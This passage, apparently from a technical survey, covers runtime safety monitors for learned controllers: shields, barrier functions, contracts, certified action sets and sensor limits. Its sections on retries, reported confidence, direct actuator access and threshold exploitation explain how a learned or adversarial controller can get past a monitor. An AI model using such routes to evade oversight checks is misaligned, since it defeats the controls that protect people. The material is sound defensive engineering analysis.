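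Combining the two gives a graph for a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent. The controller picks an action, and the opponent picks the worst next state that the model allows. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) calls a state safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids forbidden states whatever the opponent does. To find the safe states, a program deletes all forbidden states, then repeatedly deletes any state in which every available action could lead to a deleted one, until there are no more to delete. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if all its possible next states are in that region.

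In a small example, a robot moves along a row of cells towards a cliff at cell 0. Its distance from the cliff is between 1 and 10 cells, and its speed is between 0 and 3. In each step the controller can raise the speed by one, keep it or lower it by one. The robot then advances by its new speed, and if it is moving it may slip one cell further.

| Speed | Distances deleted in round 1 | Distances deleted in round 2 | Winning region |
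|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | None | None | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | None | 3 to 10 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 to 10 |

At distance 2 and speed 2, the controller's best choice is to slow to speed 1. The robot then advances one cell and may slip another, which takes it over the cliff, so the program deletes this state in round 1. At distance 5 and speed 3, slowing down can't immediately take the robot over the cliff, but it may leave the robot at distance 2 and speed 2. The program has already deleted that state from the graph, so it deletes this one in round 2. It finds nothing more to delete in round 3.

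Suppose the robot is at distance 5 and speed 1, and the learned controller selects the action "speed up". The robot would still be two or three cells from the cliff after that step, but the shield blocks the action because at distance 2 and speed 2 the controller could no longer guarantee stopping in time. At distance 6, the shield would allow the same action.

Alshiekh and colleagues design their shields so that the shielded system never breaks the rule, even while the controller is still learning, and so that the shield forbids only actions that could endanger safety. A shield can either give the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace forbidden actions after the controller chooses them.

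The proof relies on the model to show that every state that can follow a permitted action is in the winning region. This holds for the real system only if the model includes everything the system can do. If the robot can slip two cells, the shield still lets it reach distance 3 at speed 2. From there, even if it slows to speed 1, it may move three cells and go over the cliff. Including slips that never happen is safe, but the shield will then forbid more than it needs to.

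### Control barrier functions: correcting the command

Switching to full braking is abrupt, and switching back and forth near the edge of the recoverable set can wear out brakes and motors. A monitor based on a control barrier function instead changes the proposed command only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

The method applies to systems whose motion has the form

**ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u**

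where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f describes how the system moves without a command and g describes the effect of the command u. Engineers also need a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. One can think of h as a safety margin. The monitor requires that

**∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0**

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, the list of its rates of change in each direction. The first term is then the rate at which the margin changes over time. The function α increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. A large margin may therefore shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all.

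Out of all the commands that satisfy this inequality and that the motors can carry out, the monitor chooses the one closest to the learned controller's command u_des:

**u_act = the permitted u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖²**

If the proposed command already satisfies the inequality, it goes through unchanged.

For the spacecraft, a suitable margin is h = 2d − v². If a is the acceleration towards the object, the margin changes at the rate −2v(1 + a). With α(h) = h, the monitor requires that

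**−2v(1 + a) + 2d − v² ≥ 0.**

Suppose again that the speed is 4 m/s and the controller commands full acceleration, a = 1. At 16 m the inequality allows any a up to 1, so the monitor changes nothing. At 10 m it allows at most −0.5, so the spacecraft brakes at half strength. At 8 m, where the margin is zero, it allows only full braking. The Simplex monitor would still have allowed full acceleration at 10 m. Engineers can also make the barrier monitor intervene later. With α(h) = 10h, it would not intervene at this speed until the spacecraft was 8.8 m away.

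The theorem is that if h starts at zero or above and the inequality always holds, h never becomes negative. To become negative, h would first have to reach zero. At that point α(h) is also zero, so the inequality means that h is not decreasing. The full proof also needs smoothness conditions on the functions.

Some permitted command must always satisfy the inequality, or the monitor will have nothing to choose. In this example full braking always does, because with a = −1 the first term vanishes, leaving only the margin, which is nonnegative inside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the key challenge of the method. The obvious candidate often fails. For example, if the margin were just the distance d, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the monitor couldn't use the inequality to choose a command.

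The proof depends on the model because it assumes that ∇h · (f + gu) is the margin's actual rate of change. If the thrusters deliver only 80% of their rated force, then at 8 m and 4 m/s the monitor commands full braking and calculates that the margin is constant, but the margin actually shrinks by 1.6 per second and the spacecraft leaves the safe set. Checking whether f and g still fit the observed motion requires a separate monitor, such as one generated with a method called ModelPlex.

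### When the rule allows some risk

The shields described so far forbid every action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely that outcome is. On a slippery floor, they may forbid almost every action. Engineers can instead model the system as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and require the probability of ever reaching a bad state to stay below a limit.

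The standard way to compute such a shield is to assign each action a risk, the probability of reaching a bad state if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that adds these shields to common training programs. In one test, agents had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Agents shielded with a threshold of 1% or 0.1% soon earned high rewards and rarely fell in, while unshielded agents kept falling in throughout training. The user has to supply the model, except in the grid worlds that come with the software, and for now the software handles only small models.

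Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold. This holds for the whole run if the threshold is zero, but only for each action separately if it is higher, because the calculation assumes safe behaviour after that action and a learned controller may take another risk.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pass three hazards, each with a 10% chance of a crash. It can go around the first two but not the third. Suppose the limit on total risk is 20%. The shield lets the robot take the first hazard, because it could still go around the second, for a total risk of 19%. At the second hazard, the risk from taking it and then the third is also 19%, so the shield permits that too. A robot that goes straight through all three therefore crashes with a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%,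 which is above the limit.

In this case the shield needs only a memory, so that it can block the second risk if the robot has already taken the first. But Heck and colleagues prove that memory does not always help. Suppose a robot is sent left or right at random, with equal probability. On either side it can act safely or take an action that is certain to end in disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A controller that takes the disastrous action on only one side, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always ends in disaster.

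When the robot is on the left and proposes the reckless action, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on the right. If the shield permits the reckless action on both sides, the risk can reach 100%. If it forbids the action on either side, it interferes with a controller that was already within the limit. For every limit strictly between zero and one, Heck and colleagues construct a model in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with every controller that already meets it. When the limit is zero, a shield can do both.

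The reason is similar to the one for information flow. A limit on probability concerns all the runs that could occur, but a shield observes only one. It can still guarantee the limit by enforcing a stricter rule, such as always permitting recklessness on the left and never on the right. Heck and colleagues call a shield "saturated" if it guarantees the limit and would lose that guarantee by accepting any further controller.

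They also give two methods for building such shields gradually. An offline shield starts from the strictest shield and adds permissions from logs of what a controller has tried, as long as the worst-case risk stays within the limit. An online shield does the same between runs. For comparison, they tested a common shield that has no guarantee and blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a fixed amount. The table gives their results for a controller that pursues its task and ignores safety, with a risk limit of 20%. Each entry shows the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the controller's actions that the shield permitted.

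| Task | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Fixed-amount shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 93.6% | 12.5%; 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87.0% | 9.7%; 90.8% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% | 20.0%; 74.3% |

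The zero-risk shield blocked 98% of the controller's actions in the corridor, although the controller was already within the limit. The fixed-amount shield broke the limit in two of the four tasks, where it blocked nothing. On the large drone map, it did better than the guaranteed shields because it stayed within the limit and permitted more actions. But no theorem covers this shield, so measurement was the only way to find out how it would perform.

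An online shield has to wait until the end of a run before it adds permissions. Updating after every step could break the limit, even though each version of the shield would guarantee it by itself. In the left-right example, the robot would get permission to be reckless on whichever side it went to, so disaster would be certain over many runs.

These guarantees require the model's probabilities to be right, whereas the earlier proofs require only that the model be right about which states can follow an action. This is because a proof about risk multiplies the probability of each next state by the risk from that state onwards. Suppose that each hazard in the three-hazard example really has a 12% chance of a crash. A shield that lets the robot take only one avoidable risk then allows a total risk of 22.6%, which breaks the 20% limit even though every event that occurs is possible in the model.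 *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this weakness with shields for models whose probabilities are uncertain.

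## What the proof must demand of the learned controller

The proofs for Simplex, shields and barrier functions hold whatever commands the learned controller proposes, but they depend on the plant, the sensors and the computer, all of which the controller can affect. Engineers use contracts to record what each part of a system relies on, and they can use the same contracts to check whether a monitor really assumes nothing about the controller.

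### Contracts and how they combine

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees as long as A holds. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) treats A and G as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour can be one complete history of the system. A component meets the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G.

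This definition places no condition on behaviours outside A, so (A, G) is the same contract as (A, G ∪ ¬A), where ¬A contains every behaviour that breaks the assumption. Any behaviour that breaks the assumption therefore satisfies the contract, including a crash.

Suppose the supplier of a car's distance sensor offers the contract "if there is no fog, the measured distance is within half a metre of the true distance". The monitor's contract is "if the measured distance is within half a metre of the true distance, the car never hits the obstacle". With both contracts written in the second form, Incer and colleagues give this formula for the combination:

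**C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)**

The combined guarantee is that both components satisfy their contracts. The combined assumption contains the behaviours that satisfy both components' assumptions, plus those in which a component violates its own contract. Adding the second group is harmless because those behaviours never occur if both components work. In this example, they include every fog-free run in which the sensor is off by more than half a metre, so the combined assumption no longer has to exclude sensor errors. For working components, the only remaining assumption is "no fog". If the car hits something in fog, both suppliers may have kept their contracts.

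Contracts can also fail to ensure safety when they depend on each other in a circle. For example, two robots in a loading bay might each guarantee to stay below 1 m/s as long as the other does. If both drive at 3 m/s, both assumptions are false, so both robots meet their contracts while breaking the speed limit. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove that this cannot happen exactly when each component's guarantee implies whatever its neighbours assume about it and no chain of breakable assumptions leads back to where it began. At least one of the two robots must therefore keep to the limit whatever the other does.

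The same circle can arise between a monitor and a controller. The monitor's developers may assume that training has made full acceleration near obstacles very rare, while the controller's developers assume that the monitor will block dangerous commands. The circle disappears if the monitor's contract covers every command the controller could propose, because the controller then has no assumption to violate.

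### A certified set and a single route to the actuators

Wan and colleagues work out when a monitor reaches this ideal. Before each decision, their monitor computes a certified set of actions that should all be viable. If the controller proposes an action from the set, the system carries it out, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Their Theorem 1 has three main premises:

- **No bypass.** The controller can reach the actuators only through this rule. Nothing it reports can change the certified set, apart from the past actions and measurements that the monitor already uses.
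- **Bounded error.** At step t, the probability that the set contains even one nonviable action is at most αₜ, for every controller and every history.
- **Design-time certificate.** If the system carries out only viable actions and correctly started fallbacks, it never breaks the safety rule, except with a probability of at most η. This too must hold for every controller.

Over T steps, any controller then satisfies

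**P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.**

The theorem holds even if the controller is adversarial and knows the contents of the certified set, all the noise so far, and the true state of the system, which the monitor can only estimate.

If every certified set in a run is correct and the design-time certificate applies, every action is either a viable proposal or part of a fallback that took over while it could still rescue the system, so the run is safe. A violation therefore requires at least one certified set to be wrong or the certificate to fail, and the bound holds because the probability of a violation can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of these events. The calculation doesn't use the controller's own probabilities, so replacing the controller halfway through a run leaves the bound unchanged.

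The premise must cover every action in the set, not just typical ones, because a controller that knows the true state can propose a nonviable action whenever the set contains one. Wan and colleagues therefore prove that the worst-case probability of carrying out a nonviable proposal equals the probability that the set contains a nonviable action. This result doesn't give the probability of an accident, since the system may still stay safe after a nonviable action, though the design no longer assures a rescue.

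The sum grows with the length of the run. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, so an error probability of one in a million per decision adds up to a bound of 3.6% per hour. A monitor that computes the set without randomness can avoid much of this growth, because the set is wrong only if the true state is outside the monitor's estimated region of possible states. Simplex, shields and barrier functions are special cases in which the monitor has the exact state and every αₜ is zero. A second theorem in the same paper establishes a limit on what any monitor can achieve when the sensors cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one.

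### Retries, reported confidence and other ways round the monitor

Some monitors test each proposed action by itself, using a simulation, a statistical test or another neural network. Engineers may adjust the test until it accepts a bad action no more than 5% of the time. Wan and colleagues show that the risk per decision can be far higher than 5% if the controller may try again after a rejection.

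Suppose a robot can move in 50 directions, there is an obstacle in each, and a separate noisy sensor for each direction wrongly reports it clear 5% of the time. The controller proposes one direction after another until the monitor accepts one. If the sensor errors are independent, the monitor rejects all of the first k proposals with a probability of 0.95ᵏ, so it accepts a bad one with a probability of

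**1 − 0.95ᵏ.**

This probability is 5% for one try, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Repeated tries can occur even when the controller isn't hostile, because developers often have a planner generate many candidates and use one that passes, or let it try again after a rejection.

The result depends on how the errors are related. If they all occur together, the risk of passing a bad action stays at 5% however many times the controller tries. If no two ever occur together, each try adds another 5%, and a bad action is certain to pass within 20 tries. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related must plan for this worst case. To keep the total risk at 5%, they could limit the controller to 50 tries and reduce the error rate of each test to 0.1%. Without a limit on tries, no fixed error rate above zero would be low enough.

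Retries are harmless if the test makes no random errors. The braking car's monitor, for example, compares a distance with the value a formula gives. If the distance and the model are correct, only viable commands can pass, however many times the controller tries.

A monitor can safely use the controller's suggestions to remove actions from the certified set, but not to skip the check when the controller reports high confidence. A hostile controller would report full confidence every time, and no bound below 100% would then hold. Skipping the check is also risky with a controller that nobody designed to be hostile. If confident proposals always pass and some of them earn a high reward, training will tend to raise the reported confidence whether or not the actions are safe.

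Direct access to the actuators causes harm in proportion to how often it occurs. If the controller can write directly to the motors 1% of the time and always chooses nonviable actions, at least 1% of its choices reach the motors unchecked. The theorem also covers only one gate. A car with separate gates for steering and braking would need a new calculation, because what one gate can infer about the state may depend on decisions by the other gate that it doesn't observe.

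### How a controller can strain the other assumptions

The words "for every controller" in the premises are hard to satisfy. The general theorem contains no assumption about the learned controller, but the controller influences which runs occur. An assumption that holds in almost every run with one controller can fail regularly with another. If P_C is the probability of an event when controller C is in charge, the theorem gives

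**P_C(violation) ≤ P_C(at least one assumption fails),**

and the right-hand side can change whenever C does.

Suppose that worn tyres reduce the car's braking from 6 to 5.5 m/s², but the monitor still calculates with 6. A cautious controller travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake fully 50 m from the obstacle and stops after 36.4 m. A second controller waits until the car is 36.01 m away, exactly at the monitor's threshold, and accelerates for another tenth of a second. The fallback then needs 37.1 m to stop but has only 34.0 m, so the car hits the obstacle at 5.8 m/s. The tyres and the monitor are the same in both cases, and everything the second controller proposed was safe according to the monitor's model.

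Reinforcement learning can easily produce the second controller. If the controller is rewarded for arriving quickly and the monitor prevents every crash during training, braking early only delays arrival. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training robots behind a safety filter, leaves any safety term out of the task reward so that safety and speed don't compete. The filter still affects what the robot learns, because it changes what happens after the robot proposes an unsafe action.

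A controller can also take the system into states where nobody has checked the model. If engineers fitted a braking model to test drives below 30 m/s, its predictions for 50 m/s are untested. They can add a speed limit to the monitor's rule to keep the vehicle inside the tested range. This works for quantities that the monitor can measure, such as speed, but not for a patch of ice that its sensors can't detect.

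Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that proofs made in advance assume that both the formal model and the training environment represent real operation well, and either can be wrong. The paper proposes turning the monitor's yes-or-no answer into a number that measures how far an action is from being unsafe. Developers could include this margin in the reward to encourage the controller to stay well away from unsafe actions. They could also compare the margins in training with those in use, since a difference may mean that conditions have changed.

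### Controllers that learn with the monitor switched on

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest direct test of how monitors affect training, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten for each combination of task, training algorithm, monitor and reward scheme, and tested each 100 times with and without a monitor. In one task, a simulated spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and falls as the spacecraft gets closer.

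The table shows the results for docking in two dimensions with PPO, a common training algorithm. Two of the monitors switch to a fallback and two use barrier functions. In each pair, one monitor uses a safe set that engineers computed in advance, and the other simulates the fallback during the run. Some agents lost a little reward each time the monitor intervened.

| Monitor used in training | Penalty for interventions | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps with an intervention, monitor on | Steps over the limit, monitor off |
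|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, set computed in advance | No | 85% | 83% | 242 of 349 | 155 of 230 |
| Switching, set computed in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 of 710 | 1 of 703 |
| Switching, simulates fallback | No | 92% | 34% | 137 of 483 | 148 of 176 |
| Switching, simulates fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% | 108 of 605 | 148 of 415 |
| Barrier, set computed in advance | No | 96% | 23% | 288 of 327 | 127 of 137 |
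| Barrier, set computed in advance | Yes | 93% | 80% | 199 of 512 | 153 of 391 |
| Barrier, simulates fallback | No | 96% | 19% | 290 of 329 | 115 of 124 |
| Barrier, simulates fallback | Yes | 95% | 77% | 205 of 503 | 156 of 364 |

Without a penalty, agents trained with a barrier monitor docked 96% of the time with the monitor on and about 20% of the time with it off. The monitor changed their commands on nearly nine steps out of ten, so much of the control came from the monitor. The penalty reduced the agents' dependence on monitors but removed it completely for only one of the four monitors.

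The first row shows why engineers shouldn't judge dependence on the monitor by task success alone. Without it, these agents docked almost as often but broke the speed limit on two thirds of their steps.

Agents did not always become dependent on the monitor. In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum with PPO, agents that trained with a monitor did as well without it, whether or not they had been penalized for interventions. The exception was agents that learned from the monitor's corrected commands instead of their own. They kept the pendulum within its safety limit for all 200 steps with the monitor on, but for only about 65 steps with it off. In three-dimensional docking, agents that had trained with a penalty and a switching monitor that simulates the fallback docked 89% of the time with the monitor on and 92% with it off. Results also varied between agents that differed only in the random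 seed used for training. Agents trained with SAC, the other algorithm, rarely docked under any conditions, so they provide little evidence about dependence in the docking tasks.

The number of interventions is also an imperfect measure of danger. Hamilton and colleagues trained some agents with a penalty for breaking the limit instead of a monitor. In tests without a monitor, these agents broke the limit on only about one step per run. But a barrier monitor that simulates the fallback changed their commands on 138 of 751 steps. Barrier monitors act early, so many of their interventions change commands that would have done no harm.

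A similar effect appeared in a later experiment with controllers that choose how long to wait between commands. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the monitor and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a pole on a cart. According to the paper, this happens because the monitor shapes what the controller can learn and gives it a safety floor to use.

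Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts that an agent may come to depend on its filter but says this is not a problem if the filter stays on during deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and deploying a controller with the same filter need not reduce the performance it eventually reaches. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in both stages, because the controller then learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

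These arguments are sound as long as the monitor works and its model is right. A controller that depends on the monitor is then as safe as any other, because the safety theorem does not rely on the controller. If the monitor fails, an agent that drives safely by itself still offers some protection, whereas one that broke the limit on 115 of 124 steps offers almost none. Engineers who want to count the controller as a second line of defence therefore have to test it with the monitor off.

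Learned filters raise a further problem. *FAITH* and *Turning Safety into Competence* both use neural networks to judge which actions are safe, so there is no proof that every action they accept is viable. Training a controller through such a filter resembles the retry example on a much larger scale, because it tries huge numbers of actions and reinforces those that pass and earn a reward. These may include actions that the filter accepts by mistake, so an error rate measured before training could understate how often the filter is wrong about the finished controller's actions. *FAITH* partly addresses this by updating the filter during training and keeping earlier unsafe experiences in its data.

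### When people and other machines react

Pedestrians and other drivers are part of the controlled system, and they respond to what the controller does. Many planners predict their movements and use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide how much extra distance to keep. An engineer might record 1,000 runs, note the largest prediction error in each and choose a radius that covers slightly more than 90% of these errors. In a new run, the pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of staying within that radius of the predicted path, if the conditions are the same as in the recorded runs.

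Using the radius changes those conditions. The car keeps a different distance and pedestrians respond differently, so the old errors no longer represent the new ones. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, one that the controller itself causes.

The researchers simulated three vehicles that reacted to one another, with a target of at most 10% missed predictions. After a single calibration, 40.4% of the predictions missed. Four rounds of recalibration reduced this to 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor each time reduced it to 7.1%. Collisions were much rarer, occurring in 2.3% of runs after the single calibration.

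In a test with two vehicles and a 15% target, the single calibration instead made the margin too large. It missed only 0.3% of the time, and the planner became so cautious that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. An engineer therefore can't tell in advance whether the shift will make the margin too small or too large. Repeating the calibration may not solve the problem. In the three-vehicle test, the radii began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds without retraining the predictor.

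*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car and a predictor that ignores this reaction. When the radius around the predicted position was calibrated only once, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within it fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating it after every change of plan also gave a share of nearly zero in the early rounds. These figures measure missed predictions rather than collisions, because a pedestrian who steps away from the car can leave the radius without being hit.

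Their repair makes the radius larger to allow for the effect of changing it. Suppose the latest runs support a radius q, which is smaller than the current radius r_old. Instead of adopting q immediately, the planner uses the r_new that satisfies

**r_new = q + κ(r_old − r_new),**

where κ limits how much further the others could stray from their predicted paths for each metre by which the radius changes. In a test with quadcopters, the radius started at 8 m, the first runs supported 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6. The rule gives 3.82 m, because 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) is 3.82. After five rounds the radius was about 1 m.

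No method in the quadcopter test caused a collision, even without the repair. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because the other aircraft had all learned the same collision-avoiding policy in a group, so they hardly reacted to small changes in one member's behaviour. The test therefore shows that the repair can shrink a margin without losing safety, but it is weak evidence that the repair prevents accidents.

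The value of κ depends on how strongly people react and on how much the planner's commands change when the radius does. The second factor requires an assumption about the controller, so the contract no longer allows every controller. Other repairs offer weaker guarantees. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one recent method limits only the long-run average of missed predictions, while another guarantees that repeated updates converge but not that the predictions are reliable after each update.

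Wan and colleagues conclude that calibrating on one controller's runs does not by itself give a bound for all controllers. A fixed limit on sensor noise can give such a bound if it holds whatever the controller does. Developers who rely on calibrated margins can't keep the old safety argument when they replace the controller, so they have to calibrate again or prove a limit on how much the replacement changes other people's behaviour.

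### What "outside the assumptions" can mean

If the monitor's contract allows every proposal from the learned controller, an investigator cannot correctly blame an accident on a proposal that was "outside the modelled assumptions". But the contract must still limit how much memory and processor time the controller uses.

Suppose the controller occupies the processor so long that the car's monitor runs only every 0.3 s instead of every 0.1 s. From the same threshold of 36.01 m, the car can now accelerate for 0.3 s before the fallback takes over, and then hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s even though its brakes work perfectly. The monitor allowed every proposal the controller made, but the controller's use of the processor made the assumption that the monitor runs every 0.1 s false.

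If the controller only made proposals and did not interfere with the computer, the false assumption must concern something else, and the investigator should identify it. In the crash with worn tyres, the false assumption was that the brakes deliver 6 m/s². Retraining the controller to brake earlier would prevent that crash but leave the wrong braking figure in the monitor. Changing that figure to 5.5 m/s² would make the monitor intervene earlier with every controller.

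Sometimes engineers can't find a figure that is both safe and practical, for example because a pedestrian might do almost anything if a car drives aggressively enough. They can then add a condition on the controller to the contract, such as a limit on how sharply it accelerates near people. If the monitor can enforce the condition, the proof still covers every controller. Otherwise, it covers only controllers that meet the condition, and somebody has to check each new version before it goes on the road.

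## When the monitor's picture of the state is wrong

The braking monitor compares the measured distance to the obstacle with a threshold, and its proof assumes that the measurement is correct. Suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 3 m. At 20 m/s, the monitor permits acceleration when the sensor shows 36.01 m, but the obstacle is really 33.01 m away, too close for the car to stop even if it braked at once. The car accelerates for a tenth of a second, then brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s.

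Every line of the proof is still correct, because the theorem covers only runs in which the monitor has the true distance. A car that accelerates fully from the threshold would come to rest e metres beyond the obstacle, where e is the sensor error. Its speed at the obstacle is therefore the speed that full braking removes in e metres:

**impact speed = √(2be)**

Even an error of half a metre gives an impact at 2.4 m/s.

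### Permitting only what is safe in every possible state

If engineers know that the error never exceeds 3 m, the monitor can subtract 3 m from every reading. It then permits acceleration only when the sensor shows at least 39.01 m. If the measured speed may also be 0.5 m/s too low, the monitor must use 20.5 m/s in its calculation, which raises the required reading to 40.77 m.

The same repair works for any system. Let C be the set of states that the measurements cannot exclude, and A_viable(x) the set of viable actions in state x. The monitor permits only the actions that are viable in every state in C:

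**A_common(C) = ⋂ A_viable(x), taken over all x in C**

The true state is in C, so every permitted action is viable in it and the original safety argument applies again. Wan and colleagues point out that a better sensor then makes the monitor less cautious but no safer, because shrinking C can only add permitted actions. A poor sensor makes the car slow. For example, if it reads 3 m too short, the monitor starts forbidding acceleration at 42 m, although 36 m would be enough.

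When no action is viable in every state in C, the monitor switches to the fallback, which then has to work from all of them. Full braking works from any of these states because it needs no measurements. A fallback that steers onto the hard shoulder relies on an estimate of the car's position, so it needs its own error analysis.

Often there is no firm limit on the error, and C has to be a confidence set, a region that contains the true state with a stated probability. For this case Wan and colleagues prove that, for any controller,

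**P(violation) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.**

Γ is the probability that the true state is outside its confidence set at some point during the run. Each εₜ is the probability that the monitor permits an action outside A_common at step t, and η is the residual risk of the design-time certificate. If the monitor computes A_common exactly, without random sampling, every εₜ is zero and the bound is Γ + η.

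Engineers can easily underestimate Γ. Suppose a state has 13 variables, each with a 95% confidence interval. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain their true values only 51% of the time. To raise that to 95%, engineers can widen each interval from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations.

Calibrated intervals can fail with a new controller even if nobody reacts to it, because errors are often larger in some states than in others. Suppose a camera system exceeds its stated error in 1% of images taken near the centre of a runway and in 30% of those taken near the edge. The overall rate is 1.6% for a controller that spends 2% of its time near the edge and 15.5% for one that spends half its time there, although the camera is the same. A rate guaranteed to hold for every controller would have to be 30%, the rate near the edge.

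### When two states look alike

Wan and colleagues' second theorem concerns two states, x and x′, and an action a that is viable in x but not in x′. It relates three quantities:

- α, the error rate, is the probability that the monitor's certified set contains a nonviable action when the state is x′.
- β, the refusal rate, is the probability that the monitor refuses a when the state is x.
- δ, the distinguishability, is the largest difference between the probabilities that x and x′ give to any event the monitor can observe. It is 0 if the states always look the same and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

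For every monitor,

**α + β + δ ≥ 1.**

The proof is short. In state x, the monitor permits a with probability 1 − β. In state x′, where permitting a is an error, it does so with probability at most α. The monitor's decision depends only on what it observes and possibly on its own random choices, so these two probabilities can differ by at most δ. Therefore 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the theorem. The argument holds however the monitor works, so more computing power or a better algorithm can't avoid this bound.

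Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is either 37 m or 35 m away. Acceleration is viable at 37 m but not at 35 m. If the sensor's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m, δ is 0.38. A monitor that allows acceleration at 35 m only 1% of the time must then refuse it at 37 m, where it is harmless, at least 61% of the time. Even the best possible test does worse than this limit, refusing it 91% of the time. Averaging ten sensors with independent errors raises δ to 0.89 and lowers the best test's refusal rate to 20%. If all ten sensors make the same error, for example because of fog, averaging them does not help.

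In the extreme case, δ is zero, as when a road looks the same to a car's sensors whether or not a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. A monitor that lets the car pass at full speed 95% of the time when nobody is there also does so 95% of the time when somebody is. More measurements don't help if every available measurement looks the same in both states.

α is the error rate when the dangerous state is present. If pedestrians rarely stand behind vans, accidents will still be rare on average. But we can't assume this in a guarantee that covers every controller, because a controller might choose a route full of parked vans.

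The theorem leaves several options. Engineers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by fencing off the pavement from the road. The monitor can permit only actions that are viable in both states, such as passing the van at walking pace, or it can hand over to the fallback. Wan and colleagues note that a system may also deliberately accept a limited risk, although their worst-case rule does not allow this. If a manoeuvre would make the two states look different, the controller can perform it before doing anything dangerous.

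### Gathering information and estimating intentions

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) presents a robot controller that seeks out such measurements. The controller represents its uncertainty about the robot's state with thousands of guesses, called particles. After each new measurement, it copies the guesses that fit and drops those that don't. One module steers the robot towards the goal, a second moves it to places where its measurements will be informative, and a safety filter corrects the resulting command.

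The filter ranks the particles by how far each has stayed from the danger zone since the last measurement. It sets aside the 1% that came closest, then searches for commands that satisfy a barrier condition for all the remaining particles and picks the one nearest to the proposed command. If it always finds one, the robot has at least a 99% probability of staying out of the danger zone until the next measurement.

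The researchers switched the modules on and off in two simulated tasks, with 100 runs for each combination. In the line task, the robot gets its best measurements at the edge of the danger zone. In the antenna task, it can measure only its distance from an antenna.

| Modules in use | Line: stayed safe | Line: safe and reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: safe and reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
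| Goal only | 100% | 51% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal and safety filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information gathering | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

In the antenna task, the filter without information gathering kept the robot safe but almost always stopped it from reaching the goal. Information gathering prevented most of these failures. The method also ran on a real platform that floats on air bearings and finds its position by bumping into walls. The filter handled 8,000 particles 50 times a second.

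The guarantee is much weaker than these results. The 99% applies to each interval between measurements, so with five measurements a second the bound falls to 60% after ten seconds. In another simulated task, the robot would not have moved with a 99% requirement, so the researchers lowered it to 90%. The bound for ten seconds is then 0.5%, although the robot avoided the danger zone in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. The theorem also assumes that a new measurement never makes a safe estimate unsafe, and that the particles are independent samples from the correct distribution. The second assumption is only approximately true for any finite number of particles.

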